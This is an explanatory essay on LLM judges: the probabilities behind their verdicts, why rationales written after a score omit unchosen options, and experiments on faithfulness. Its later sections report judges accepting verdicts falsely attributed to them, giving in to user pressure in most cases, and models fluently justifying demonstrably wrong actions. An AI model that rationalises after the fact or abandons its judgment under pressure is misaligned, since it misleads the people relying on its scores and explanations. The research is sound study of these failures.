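# LLM judges' written rationales and the judgment options they did not choose

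## What an LLM judge produces

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, compare or rank texts. These are often answers from other language models, but can also be student essays, summaries or journal articles. The output usually consists of a verdict, such as "3" on a scale of 1 to 5 or "A is better", and a rationale, which states reasons in ordinary language. The model also computes a probability for every verdict it could have given, but most users never look at these probabilities. A 3 that was barely more probable than a 4 looks the same in the output as a 3 that was far more probable than any other score, and the rationale may not help a reader tell them apart.

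*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of LLM judges. Verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. LLM judges cost much less than human raters, and they are now used for much more than comparing chatbots. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys judges that supply the training signal for other models, screen content for safety, pick out relevant documents for a search system, or choose between an AI agent's possible next steps.

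### Scoring one text, comparing two, ranking several

Pointwise judging scores one text at a time. It suits cases where the score has to mean something on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling (turning scores into a training signal), grading against a rubric, and educational feedback as examples.

Pairwise judging puts two texts into one prompt and asks the judge which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging. Judges often favour whichever text comes first, so careful users run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. In a hybrid method, the judge sees both texts and scores each one.

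Listwise judging asks the judge to rank several texts by quality. Ranking seven texts takes one call to the model, compared with seven for pointwise judging and 21 for pairwise judging, or 42 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that a judge's preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so there is no safe way to skip some of the pairs. But pointwise judging can miss small differences that a direct comparison would catch, and a long list makes the judge more sensitive to the order of the texts.

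Each answer that the format permits is a judgment option. A scale of 1 to 5 has five. A pairwise comparison has two, or three with a tie, or five if the judge can also say "much better" and "slightly better". Seven texts can be ordered in 5,040 ways, too many to treat as a single choice. In practice the judge writes the list one place at a time, and Wang and colleagues read a separate set of probabilities at each place.

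### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, which are single characters or short strings of characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens already written, the probability of the next token is

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

An LLM judge generates each token from a probability distribution that is conditional on the tokens before it. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions with GPT-4o, relies on this property. Once a token is in the text, the model conditions on it in the same way whether it was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

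A decoding rule then picks one token based on the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a token with probability 0.38 is picked about 38 times in 100. With either rule, only the chosen token enters the text.

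OpenAI's interface can return the five most probable candidates for each token of a reply, with the natural logarithm of each probability. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, used ChatGPT 4o-mini to score journal articles from 1\* (nationally relevant) to 4\* (world leading), the scale of the UK's national research assessment. For one article the reply was "Score: 3\*", in which the digit was the fourth token, after "Score", a colon and a space. The log probabilities at that position were −0.0032 for "3", −5.753 for "2" and −9.878 for "4". Exponentiating these gives 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005. The digit "1" was not among the five candidates, so Thelwall and Yang set its probability to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

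The result is a judgment distribution, the probabilities that the judge assigns to all the judgment options for one input. The verdict is the option that the judge decodes and reports, and every other option is an unchosen option. The mode is the most probable option. The mean is the average of the options weighted by their probabilities, which is 2.997 for this article. When the verdict is a single token, greedy decoding always reports the mode, whereas sampling sometimes reports another option. The mean is never a verdict because no judge reports it, but it often predicts human preferences better than the mode does.

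Earlier tokens can affect a judge's score even before any rationale appears. In the hybrid format, the judge scores two texts in one reply, so the second score is conditioned on the first. Wang and colleagues note that obtaining the full joint distribution would require inserting each possible first score into the judge's output and reading the probabilities for the second score each time. With a paid interface, this costs more as the scale gets longer, so they used a single run with the most probable first score. Their distribution for the second text is therefore conditional on that first score.

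### Two essays with the same score

Take two fictional essays that a judge scores from 1 to 5 with greedy decoding.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 3 | 3.32 |
| Essay 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 3 | 3.01 |

The judge reports "3" for both essays. For Essay 2, nearly all the probability is on that score. For Essay 1, the unchosen options together hold 0.54, more than the verdict itself, and most of that is on 4. If the judge sampled its verdict 100 times, Essay 1 would receive about 46 threes and 38 fours, and Essay 2 about 97 threes.

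The mean for Essay 1 is 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.46 + 4 × 0.38 + 5 × 0.04 = 3.32. It reflects the lean towards 4 but loses the shape of the distribution, since a judge with 0.68 on 3 and 0.32 on 4 would have the same mean. The 0.38 is the probability that this judge, with this prompt, writes "4". How close that is to the probability that the essay deserves a 4 depends on how good the judge is.

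Real distributions of both kinds exist, although the divided example here is less divided than Essay 1. The article with 99.7% on 3\* closely resembles Essay 2. For another article, Thelwall and Yang sent the same request five times and received a 3 every time, but the probability of 3\* varied between 82% and 92%, that of 4\* between 8% and 18%, and the mean between 3.08 and 3.18. A single reading of the distribution is therefore an estimate, since the probabilities vary between identical requests, sometimes even when the reply is word for word the same. Across their 96,800 articles, the token probabilities closely, though not exactly, matched the scores that the model gave on repeated requests. Lopsided distributions were common, and in the health and life sciences the most frequent pattern was complete certainty about a 3\* or a 4\*. On material like that, most verdicts would resemble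 Essay 2, and the unchosen options would matter only for the rest.

### A losing response is not an unchosen option

In a pairwise comparison, it is easy to confuse the losing response with the verdicts the judge did not give. Suppose the judge can answer "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and answers "A is better". The losing response is B, a piece of text. The unchosen options are the verdicts "B is better" and "tie", each with its own probability. A rationale can describe B's faults at length without indicating how close the judge came to answering "B is better". This confusion cannot arise in pointwise scoring because there is no losing response. On a five-point scale, for example, the unchosen options are the other four scores.

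Zheng and colleagues include an example they chose to illustrate position bias. GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 judged it better because it was more detailed and covered more topics, such as dress code and language. When the Vicuna answer came first, GPT-4 judged that one better for the same reasons, this time citing forms of address and eye contact. In both rationales, GPT-4 compared the losing answer with the winner but gave no hint that it could have reached the opposite verdict.

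The flip shows that a fluent comparison of two responses is no guide to the margin between two verdicts. It does not prove that either verdict was close, because the judge may have put 0.95 on whichever answer came first in both orders. Only the judgment distributions would show whether it did. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in the two orders only 65% of the time, so such reversals were not rare when the answers were hard to tell apart.

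### Why people ask for rationales

Zheng and colleagues named scale and explainability as the two main advantages of LLM judges, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists detailed rationales as a benefit. Judges can write their rationales before or after the score, and the guide's template for pointwise scoring puts the reasoning first.

Researchers can use a judge's written rationales to audit its scores. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with human ratings of interpretations of quoted remarks. In some cases, the judge marked down interpretations that people had rated highly, and its explanations frequently objected to information "not explicitly stated" in the original. The researchers concluded that the judge was penalising reasonable inference and rewarding closeness to the wording. This diagnosis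 is useful if the explanations accurately describe what lowered the scores. The scores themselves lend it some support, because the judge also gave top marks to thin interpretations that stayed close to the source.

Rationales also serve as training data. Li and colleagues cite several projects in which developers had GPT-4 write rationales and feedback, then trained other judges on them. A judge trained on the written rationale for Essay 1's score of 3 can't learn from that example that the score was nearly a 4, unless someone adds the probabilities to the training data.

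Writers who want feedback and people who want to appeal have a more direct interest in the unchosen options. The writer of Essay 1 could reasonably ask for a second look, or for the one or two changes that would have raised the score to 4. The writer of Essay 2 has much less to hope for from either. A list of correct reasons may not answer such questions, because an explanation can give true reasons for a decision without reliably showing what would have changed it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines a related task, explaining why a system denied a request, and tests whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. Three LLM judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons. Those ratings barely distinguished the explanations with workable advice from the others: on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect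 separation, they reached 0.56 to 0.62. When asked about the outcome itself, one of the judges reached 0.96.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

All of these uses depend, to different degrees, on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for explanations of language models in general. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Training a program to imitate human explanations may make its explanations very plausible, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that sees a model's prediction of reoffending with an explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a case in which a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

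Reading a rationale carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. For LLM judges, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of persuasive rationales that cite features which did not cause the ranking. In their indirect test, they kept the texts fixed and changed only labels and badges that carry no evidence about quality, and both the rankings and the explanations changed substantially. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation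 in words simplifies what the model computed.

Unchosen options complicate the definition. Suppose the judge writes that Essay 1 merits a 3 because its thesis is clear but its evidence is thin. If thin evidence is why the judge favored 3 over 4, the rationale faithfully explains the verdict. But it doesn't fully describe the judgment distribution, because it omits the 0.38 probability the judge gave to a 4. The same rationale for Essay 2 would omit almost nothing.

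## Why a rationale written after the verdict depends on it

The idea that a rationale misses the unchosen options comes from one paragraph, "Natural Language Judgments", in the limitations section of Wang and colleagues' paper on judgment distributions. In their experiments, the judge either wrote a short explanation before its judgment or gave none, so they had no rationales written after a verdict to examine. They consider readable rationales a valuable part of LLM judging but say they have no method for applying the judgment distribution to them. A judge can write a rationale after giving its score, but the rationale will then depend on that score and "not reflect the distribution over the unchosen judgment options". They suggest one rationale per option as a possible remedy, but did not try it.

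A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so a rationale written after the verdict necessarily depends on that verdict. Whether the rationale fails to reflect the options the judge did not choose has to be checked in its text, because a rationale can depend on the verdict and still discuss them.

### One component of a mixture

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the text to be judged, $y$ the verdict and $r$ the rationale. For a verdict-first prompt,

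$$p(y, r \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It could equally be written with the rationale first, but the order here matches how a verdict-first judge works. The judge picks $y$ from the judgment distribution, then writes $r$ one token at a time, with $x$, $y$ and the earlier part of the rationale in its context. The rationale therefore depends on the verdict, just as the second score in the hybrid format depends on the score before it.

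Summing over the verdicts gives the probability of a rationale when the verdict is left open:

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y).$$

Statisticians call this a mixture. Each component $p(r \mid x, y)$ is the distribution over rationales the judge might write after verdict $y$, and the weights come from the judgment distribution. For Essay 1 in the earlier example, the weights are 0.46 for a verdict of 3, 0.38 for a 4, and 0.16 for the other three verdicts combined.

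Suppose the judge complains of thin evidence in 90% of its rationales for a 1 or a 2, 80% for a 3, 30% for a 4 and 10% for a 5. Across all scores, weighted by their probabilities, the chance of this complaint is 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.1, or about 59%. After a verdict of 3, it is 80%. The writer of Essay 1 is therefore more likely to read about thin evidence than the judge's full range of possible rationales would warrant.

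Greedy decoding of the verdict selects the component for 3 on every run (apart from small variations in the probabilities themselves), so the other four are never used, even if the developer samples the rationale to vary its wording. Five differently worded rationales for a 3 are therefore no evidence that 3 was much more probable than the other scores. If the judge samples its verdict instead, repeated runs draw on all five components in proportion to their weights. Reading many of these rationales would give someone a fair picture of the mixture, but the writer of the essay normally gets only one.

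How the verdict got into the text also makes no difference to the rationale. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how models rate their own answers. They paste an answer that the model generated earlier into a prompt, and note that the model's internal state just after the answer is exactly what it would have been had the model generated the answer there. Likewise, a judge given a "3" that a programmer typed in assigns the same probabilities to the possible rationales as if it had generated the "3" itself. Researchers can therefore swap verdicts and study the rationales that follow.

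### What the digit leaves out

The judge gave Essay 1 a "3" with probability 0.46 and Essay 2 a "3" with probability 0.97, but both verdicts are the same token, so the difference in probability is lost. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the same loss in judges that answer yes or no. The full signal for these judges is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the paper calls the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of it. A "yes" at 0.51 and a "yes" at 0.99 become ties, so the bare verdict is poor at ranking cases by how likely they are to be correct, and the paper's main comparisons leave it out.

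*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025, a different group from Wang, Zhang and Choi) proves that two judgment distributions can differ in spread and still produce the same discrete score. The two distributions in the proof have different means, as do those for the two essays. But different distributions can also share a mean, so the mean recovers only part of the information lost in the discrete score.

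So when the judge starts its rationale, its context contains the same verdict for both essays. If one rationale makes the decision sound closer than the other does, the difference has to come from the rest of the context, which is the essay and the instructions.

### A mean of 3.32 and a rationale for 3

Many developers report the mean as the judge's score, with good reason. Wang, Zhang and Choi found it more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons on two benchmarks of human preferences. More recently, *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) assumes the mean is the right choice and defines the judge's score as the sum of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, rather than as the most probable score.

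Adding a rationale to such a score creates a mismatch. For Essay 1, the reader would see 3.32 with a rationale that gives reasons for a 3. The judge cannot ordinarily write a rationale for 3.32, because 3.32 is not an option and the mixture has no component for it. The rationale may well explain why the essay falls short of a 4, even though the extra 0.32 comes mostly from the probability of a 4. A reader comparing the two essays would have to explain a score gap of 0.31 using two rationales for the same score.

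Rounding can worsen the mismatch between the reported score and the rationale. A judge that assigns probabilities of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5 has a mean score of 3.85, which most people would read as a 4. With greedy decoding, the judge would still pick 3 and write its rationale for that score.

The mismatch matters most when developers use separate scores to choose between two responses. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs labelled with the better one, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 9 without an explanation. In 17% of the pairs, both responses had the same most probable score. Choosing the response with the higher mean was 72% accurate on those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 35% and 69%. If the judges had then written rationales, both rationales in each of these pairs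 would have explained the same score, and the preference would have depended entirely on differences between the distributions. A developer who reports a mean should at least state which score the rationale explains.

### The distribution is still recoverable

A rationale written after the verdict could still reflect the options the judge did not choose. The prompt and the model's weights determine the judgment distribution, and both are still available when the judge writes its rationale, so the model could in principle work the distribution out again. It may not have to, because at each new token a language model can draw on the internal states it computed at earlier positions, including the position that produced the verdict.

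So a judge could write "a 4 was close" after scoring Essay 1 and "clearly a 3" after scoring Essay 2. Both rationales would depend on the verdict, and both would reflect the distribution. The factorisation allows this because $p(r \mid x, y)$ depends on $x$ as well as $y$, so the component for 3 can consist mainly of close-call rationales for one essay and mainly of confident ones for another. If Wang, Zhang and Choi meant their sentence as a deduction from conditioning, the deduction is invalid.

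Ordinary decoding does not require a written rationale to track the probabilities of the options the judge did not choose. The decoding rule picks one token and discards the rest, and no later step compares the rationale with the discarded options' probabilities. A judge can therefore write "clearly a 3" when the 3 had a probability of 0.46, even though decoding worked normally. Training might link rationales to these probabilities, but it need not, so whether a given judge's rationales track its probabilities has to be tested.

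### What would count as tracking

The test requires texts that received the same verdict with different judgment distributions. If the rationales track the distribution, they should vary systematically with it. Rationales for a 3 with probability 0.46 should read differently from those for a 3 with probability 0.97, and rationales for a 3 that was nearly a 4 should read differently from those for a 3 that was nearly a 2. A judge fails the test if it calls every 3 borderline or never calls any 3 borderline.

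Hedging is weak evidence on its own. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that expressions like "I am not very sure" may come from a learned communication style and have little to do with the model's actual uncertainty. The remedy is to check the words against the model's behaviour. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this for general answers by rating how decisively the model words each assertion and comparing that with how far its other sampled answers agree. It bases the hedges on a meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to such phrases. On a measure like this, a rationale that called Essay 1 a clear 3 would score badly, since repeated verdicts would split 46 to 38 between a 3 and a 4.

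A quantity from information theory, conditional mutual information, helps to keep this question apart from a neighbouring one. Imagine that you have read the essay and know the judge's habits well, including its judgment distribution. Someone hands you the rationale with the score blacked out. The conditional mutual information between rationale and verdict is the amount, on average, that the rationale helps you to guess the score. For one text,

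$$I(R; Y \mid X = x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \sum_r p(r \mid x, y) \log_2 \frac{p(r \mid x, y)}{p(r \mid x)},$$

which compares each component with the mixture as a whole. Take a judge that is evenly split between 3 and 4, and whose rationales either complain of thin evidence or praise a clear thesis. If it always complains after a 3 and always praises after a 4, the rationale gives the score away, and the mutual information is 1 bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the pattern holds 80% of the time, the figure is 0.28 bits. If the judge complains half the time after either score, the figure is zero, and the components are identical.

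This quantity measures how closely the judge fits its reasons to its verdict, but greedy decoding makes it zero. If the judge always gives a particular essay a 3, reading the rationale can't help you guess the verdict, even if the judge would have written something entirely different after a 4. Finding out whether it would have requires an experiment that inserts a 4 into the judge's output.

A high value also does not show that the rationale ignores the unchosen options. A judge that writes "a 3, though nearly a 4" reveals both its verdict and something about its distribution. Tracking concerns what you can learn about the distribution from the rationale once you know the verdict. You can study that only across many texts, because each text has a single distribution (apart from small variation between runs).

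Mutual information is not quite the right measure of whether a rationale tracks the judge's probabilities, because a rationale that mentions the essay's topic may identify the essay, and therefore in principle the judge's probabilities for it, without indicating how close the decision was. A more practical test would be to have people, or another model, estimate the judge's probabilities for new essays, with some seeing only the essay and the verdict and others also seeing the rationale. If the rationale doesn't improve the estimates, readers aren't learning from it how close the decision was.

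### Whether models can put their own probabilities into words

In most recent studies, researchers ask models directly about their confidence or likely behaviour, which is an easier test than checking whether models mention either one unprompted in a rationale. Very few of these studies use LLM judges.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) is the closest match to the problem of token probabilities. The researchers measured how much more probability each of 21 open models assigned to one sentence or next word than to another, then asked the models in words which was better. Most of the models did well by either method, but on the grammar items the measured and stated preferences correlated only weakly, at no more than 0.25 even within a single model. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted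 those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The answers reflected real knowledge of the language, but the experiment found no evidence that a model had special access to its own probabilities. The researchers allow that larger, closed models might behave differently.

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. The log probabilities of the answer tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers then altered the model's internal states at different positions. Changing the state just after the answer shifted the stated confidence substantially. Replacing it with the state from a question the model had answered with low confidence lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changing the state that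 had generated the answer's first token had no effect. That state contained some information about confidence, but the model did not appear to use it when stating its confidence.

This bears directly on the objection that the distribution is recoverable. Although the information was available at an earlier position, the model mostly relied on what Kumaran and colleagues interpret as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the log probabilities did. A judge that works the same way could usefully indicate whether its score of 3 is right but reveal little about whether the 3 had a probability of 0.46 or 0.97. The finding may not carry over to judging, though, because a trivia answer can run to several tokens, whose probabilities depend partly on phrasing. A score is usually one token,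 so its probability may lie closer to what the model would report.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, let them reason at length ten times, and recorded how often they favoured each action. They then asked the models to predict, without reasoning, which action they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices much more closely than its immediate answers did. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

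I would be cautious about reading this as access to a stored distribution, for two reasons.

The comparison was with quite different models, and Song, Mahowald and Hu found that a model's apparent advantage in predicting itself disappears when the comparison includes near-identical models. The prediction prompt may also simply make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues themselves conjecture something like this, as they found that the prompt spread the attention of another model, Qwen3-32B, more widely over the text.

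Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a related criticism of other experiments in which models seemed to report on their internal states. They trained simple classifiers that saw only the input, and these matched or beat the models' reports. When they scrambled the labels so that the input's meaning no longer predicted them, the tested model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. They argue that a report shows introspection only if the input alone could not have produced it, and that even this is not sufficient.

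A reader may not care whether a rationale comes from introspection. If a judge writes "borderline" because the essay would look borderline to anyone, the word is still useful. But a rationale can mislead when the judge's probabilities have a cause that rereading the text would not reveal, such as position bias. A judge may strongly favour the first of two very similar answers because it comes first, then describe the choice as close, which is accurate about the answers but not about the judge's own preference.

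Asking LLM judges for a confidence rating can work well. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, warned them that they had been overconfident in the past, and told them to argue for both answers before deciding. On subjective tasks with OpenAI's newer models, the ratings' agreement with expert scores held up better than that of scores computed from token probabilities. Stated confidence is also sometimes the only option, because Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. But Hsiao tested the ratings against human judgments, and a rating can agree with people without matching the judge's own distribution over possible verdicts.

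A developer could go further and ask for the whole distribution. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to list several possible answers with confidences that add up to 1, and *SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether models can summarise their range of answers in a single piece of text. For Essay 1, the judge would state five probabilities, which anyone with access to the token probabilities could check against the actual values, such as 0.46 for a 3 and 0.38 for a 4. Without such a check, a reader who sees "a 4 was close" cannot tell whether the judge gave the 4 a probability of 0.38 or 0.02.

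## Experiments on judges asked to explain a verdict they did not give

Researchers can test how far a judge's reasons follow the verdict in its context by changing the verdict and asking for reasons again. Psychologists have run experiments like this on people for two decades, and Wu (2026) adapted them for fifteen LLM judges in *Aligning to Illusions*.

### Choice blindness in people

In 2005 Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People notice more swaps when the swaps concern their own moral or political attitudes, but still only a third to a half.

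Wu first repeated the experiment with people doing the kind of work LLM judges now do. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. The page did not show the other reply or any "A" or "B" label. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 cases and missed the swap in the other 182 (91%). One participant had picked a reply that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by his association with Venus. The reply shown in its place called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

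The 91% figure overstates how often people made up reasons to fit the swap. Wu used language models to trace each justification to one of the two replies, and checked the classifications by hand. In 21% of the 200 cases, the justification was based on the swapped reply, as in the Lucifer example. In 34.5% it was based on the reply the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to trace. So people who miss a swap can still give reasons from their original judgment.

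### Fifteen LLM judges

The judges compared 200 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset that records which response a human annotator preferred. Each judge chose a response and gave its reasons. A user message then named the other response as the judge's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had picked B) and asked what made that response stronger. The judge's original answer stayed in the conversation. In a control condition, the message had the same wording but named the response the judge had chosen.

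DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of the 100 false messages in the pilot. In the one case where it accepted the message, it had originally chosen B because B steered the discussion towards practical steps, and had called A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false message, it wrote that A was stronger because it directly addressed the request, and that B introduced a confusing tangent. Either rationale would look reasonable on its own.

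In the main experiment, nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Most of these judges therefore do not justify whatever choice a user attributes to them, at least when their own reasoning is present and contradicts the user.

Wu also ran a version in which the judge's first turn contained only its choice, without reasons. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the fifteen judges, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1 (from 1.5% to 51.7%), and fell in one. Six judges caught nearly every false attribution with or without the reasoning, which Wu takes as a sign that they went back to the two responses. The judge's original choice was still in the conversation, so when DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution, it was agreeing with a user who contradicted that record.

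The paper's abstract makes the results sound more general than they are. It reports that acceptance jumps from near zero to over 50% when the earlier reasoning is removed, but this describes DeepSeek-R1, not the typical judge. It also says that detection relies on shallow text matching, which is a fair reading of the results for the four judges that got worse without their reasoning, but not for the six that did not need it.

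The human participants could see only one reply and had no record of their choice, while the LLM judges could see both replies and their own first answer. Comparing the two halves of the study therefore does not show that LLM judges are much less prone to choice blindness than people.

When a verdict-first judge starts its rationale, the only verdict in its context is the one it has just written, so no earlier statement conflicts with it. The same is true if a programmer typed the verdict in. The nine judges that caught almost every false attribution had a contradiction to notice, so their success does not show that they would resist a planted "4". They might defend it readily, or they might reread the essay and object, but Wu's experiment does not test this.

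A judge that accepts a swapped verdict may still have given a faithful rationale for its original one. DeepSeek-V3 may have preferred B for its practical steps, then written a second rationale to suit the user. The reversal shows that the judge can argue convincingly for either side, so a convincing rationale is poor evidence of what drove its choice. Testing whether the original rationale was faithful requires a different experiment, such as editing the input features it cites.

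### Whether close calls are easier to swap

Wu reports that judges were more likely to accept a false attribution when their first preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as strong if the judge agreed with the dataset's human label and weak if it disagreed, whatever the margin in the judgment distribution. A judge could put 0.97 on a response that the annotator rejected, and Wu would count that preference as weak. The result is therefore not direct evidence about close calls.

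The labels also don't reliably show which pairs are close. The people in Wu's experiment agreed with them only 56% of the time, and the researchers who built the dataset agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. Disagreement with the label probably picks out some difficult pairs, so the result is suggestive. A proper test would record the probability of each verdict and check whether acceptance rises as the margin shrinks.

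Open pressure had a much larger effect than a false attribution. In another condition, the user correctly named the judge's choice, said the other response was much better, and suggested that the judge reconsider. The thirteen judges with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. The other two were excluded because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false attribution. Many of the thirteen had just shown that they knew what they had chosen, so they did not abandon their verdict out of confusion about what it was. When someone appeals a score by arguing with the judge, its change of mind and new rationale are therefore not good evidence that the first verdict was close.

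### A model's own answer and someone else's

A judge might stand by a verdict because it has good reasons for it, or just because the verdict appears as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities for factual questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and read the probability of each answer from the model's output. A second prompt then gave advice from a fictitious other model and asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the rest.

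The small model Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city it was asked about.

The conditions in which the advice was also blank are the most relevant to close verdicts. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its answer less often the more confident it had been at the start. With the first answer visible, it never changed its answer, even when it had barely preferred it. If an LLM judge behaved the same way, it would keep the 3 for Essay 1 as reliably as the 3 for Essay 2, and asking it to confirm the scores would not show which verdict had been closer. Kumaran and colleagues measured only choices and confidence, so their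 experiment does not show whether a written rationale would have mentioned the doubt.

The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. So seeing the answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the answer was presented as Gemma's own.

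Gemma still rejected most planted answers in a follow-up that asked it which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, it changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its real answer in place. This rules out simple copying. It also suggests that a model is least likely to challenge a planted verdict that is hard to prove wrong, such as a 4 for an essay that might have received a 3.

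A developer who has one model explain another's verdict may not get a more critical account than the original judge would give. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to explain the actions of a separate automated agent, including 20 actions that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. The models typically presented the mistake as prudent cost control or as a response to a forecast.

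The sample is small and the named models are old, but the contrast with Kumaran and colleagues is still useful. They asked the model for a final answer, which invited it to reconsider its first one. Asking a model to explain an action instead implies that there was a good reason for it. Verdict-first judges are usually asked for this kind of explanation, since they are told to give a score and then explain it.

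### Explaining a choice made by chance

In all of these experiments, the model had made a real choice before it was asked about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines a case in which it had not. Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's program wrote "DONE" for them, so each model had the same text and was in the same state in every run, and no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

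The models behaved differently once the text contained a choice. If the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on 8 when asked. If the program instead drew an option at random from the model's own probabilities and added it to the conversation, the model's later answers matched that option about 99% of the time.

Explanations followed the same pattern, in that once an option had entered the conversation, the models explained why they had chosen it. When the prompt had also supplied a reason for the choice, such as the option being even-numbered, they repeated that reason. Shkolnikov concludes that an explanation can rationalise a choice after the fact without reporting what caused it. The evidence is weaker for explanations than for choices, because the paper gives no rate for explanations and the scoring checked only which option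 each one named, not whether its reasons made sense.

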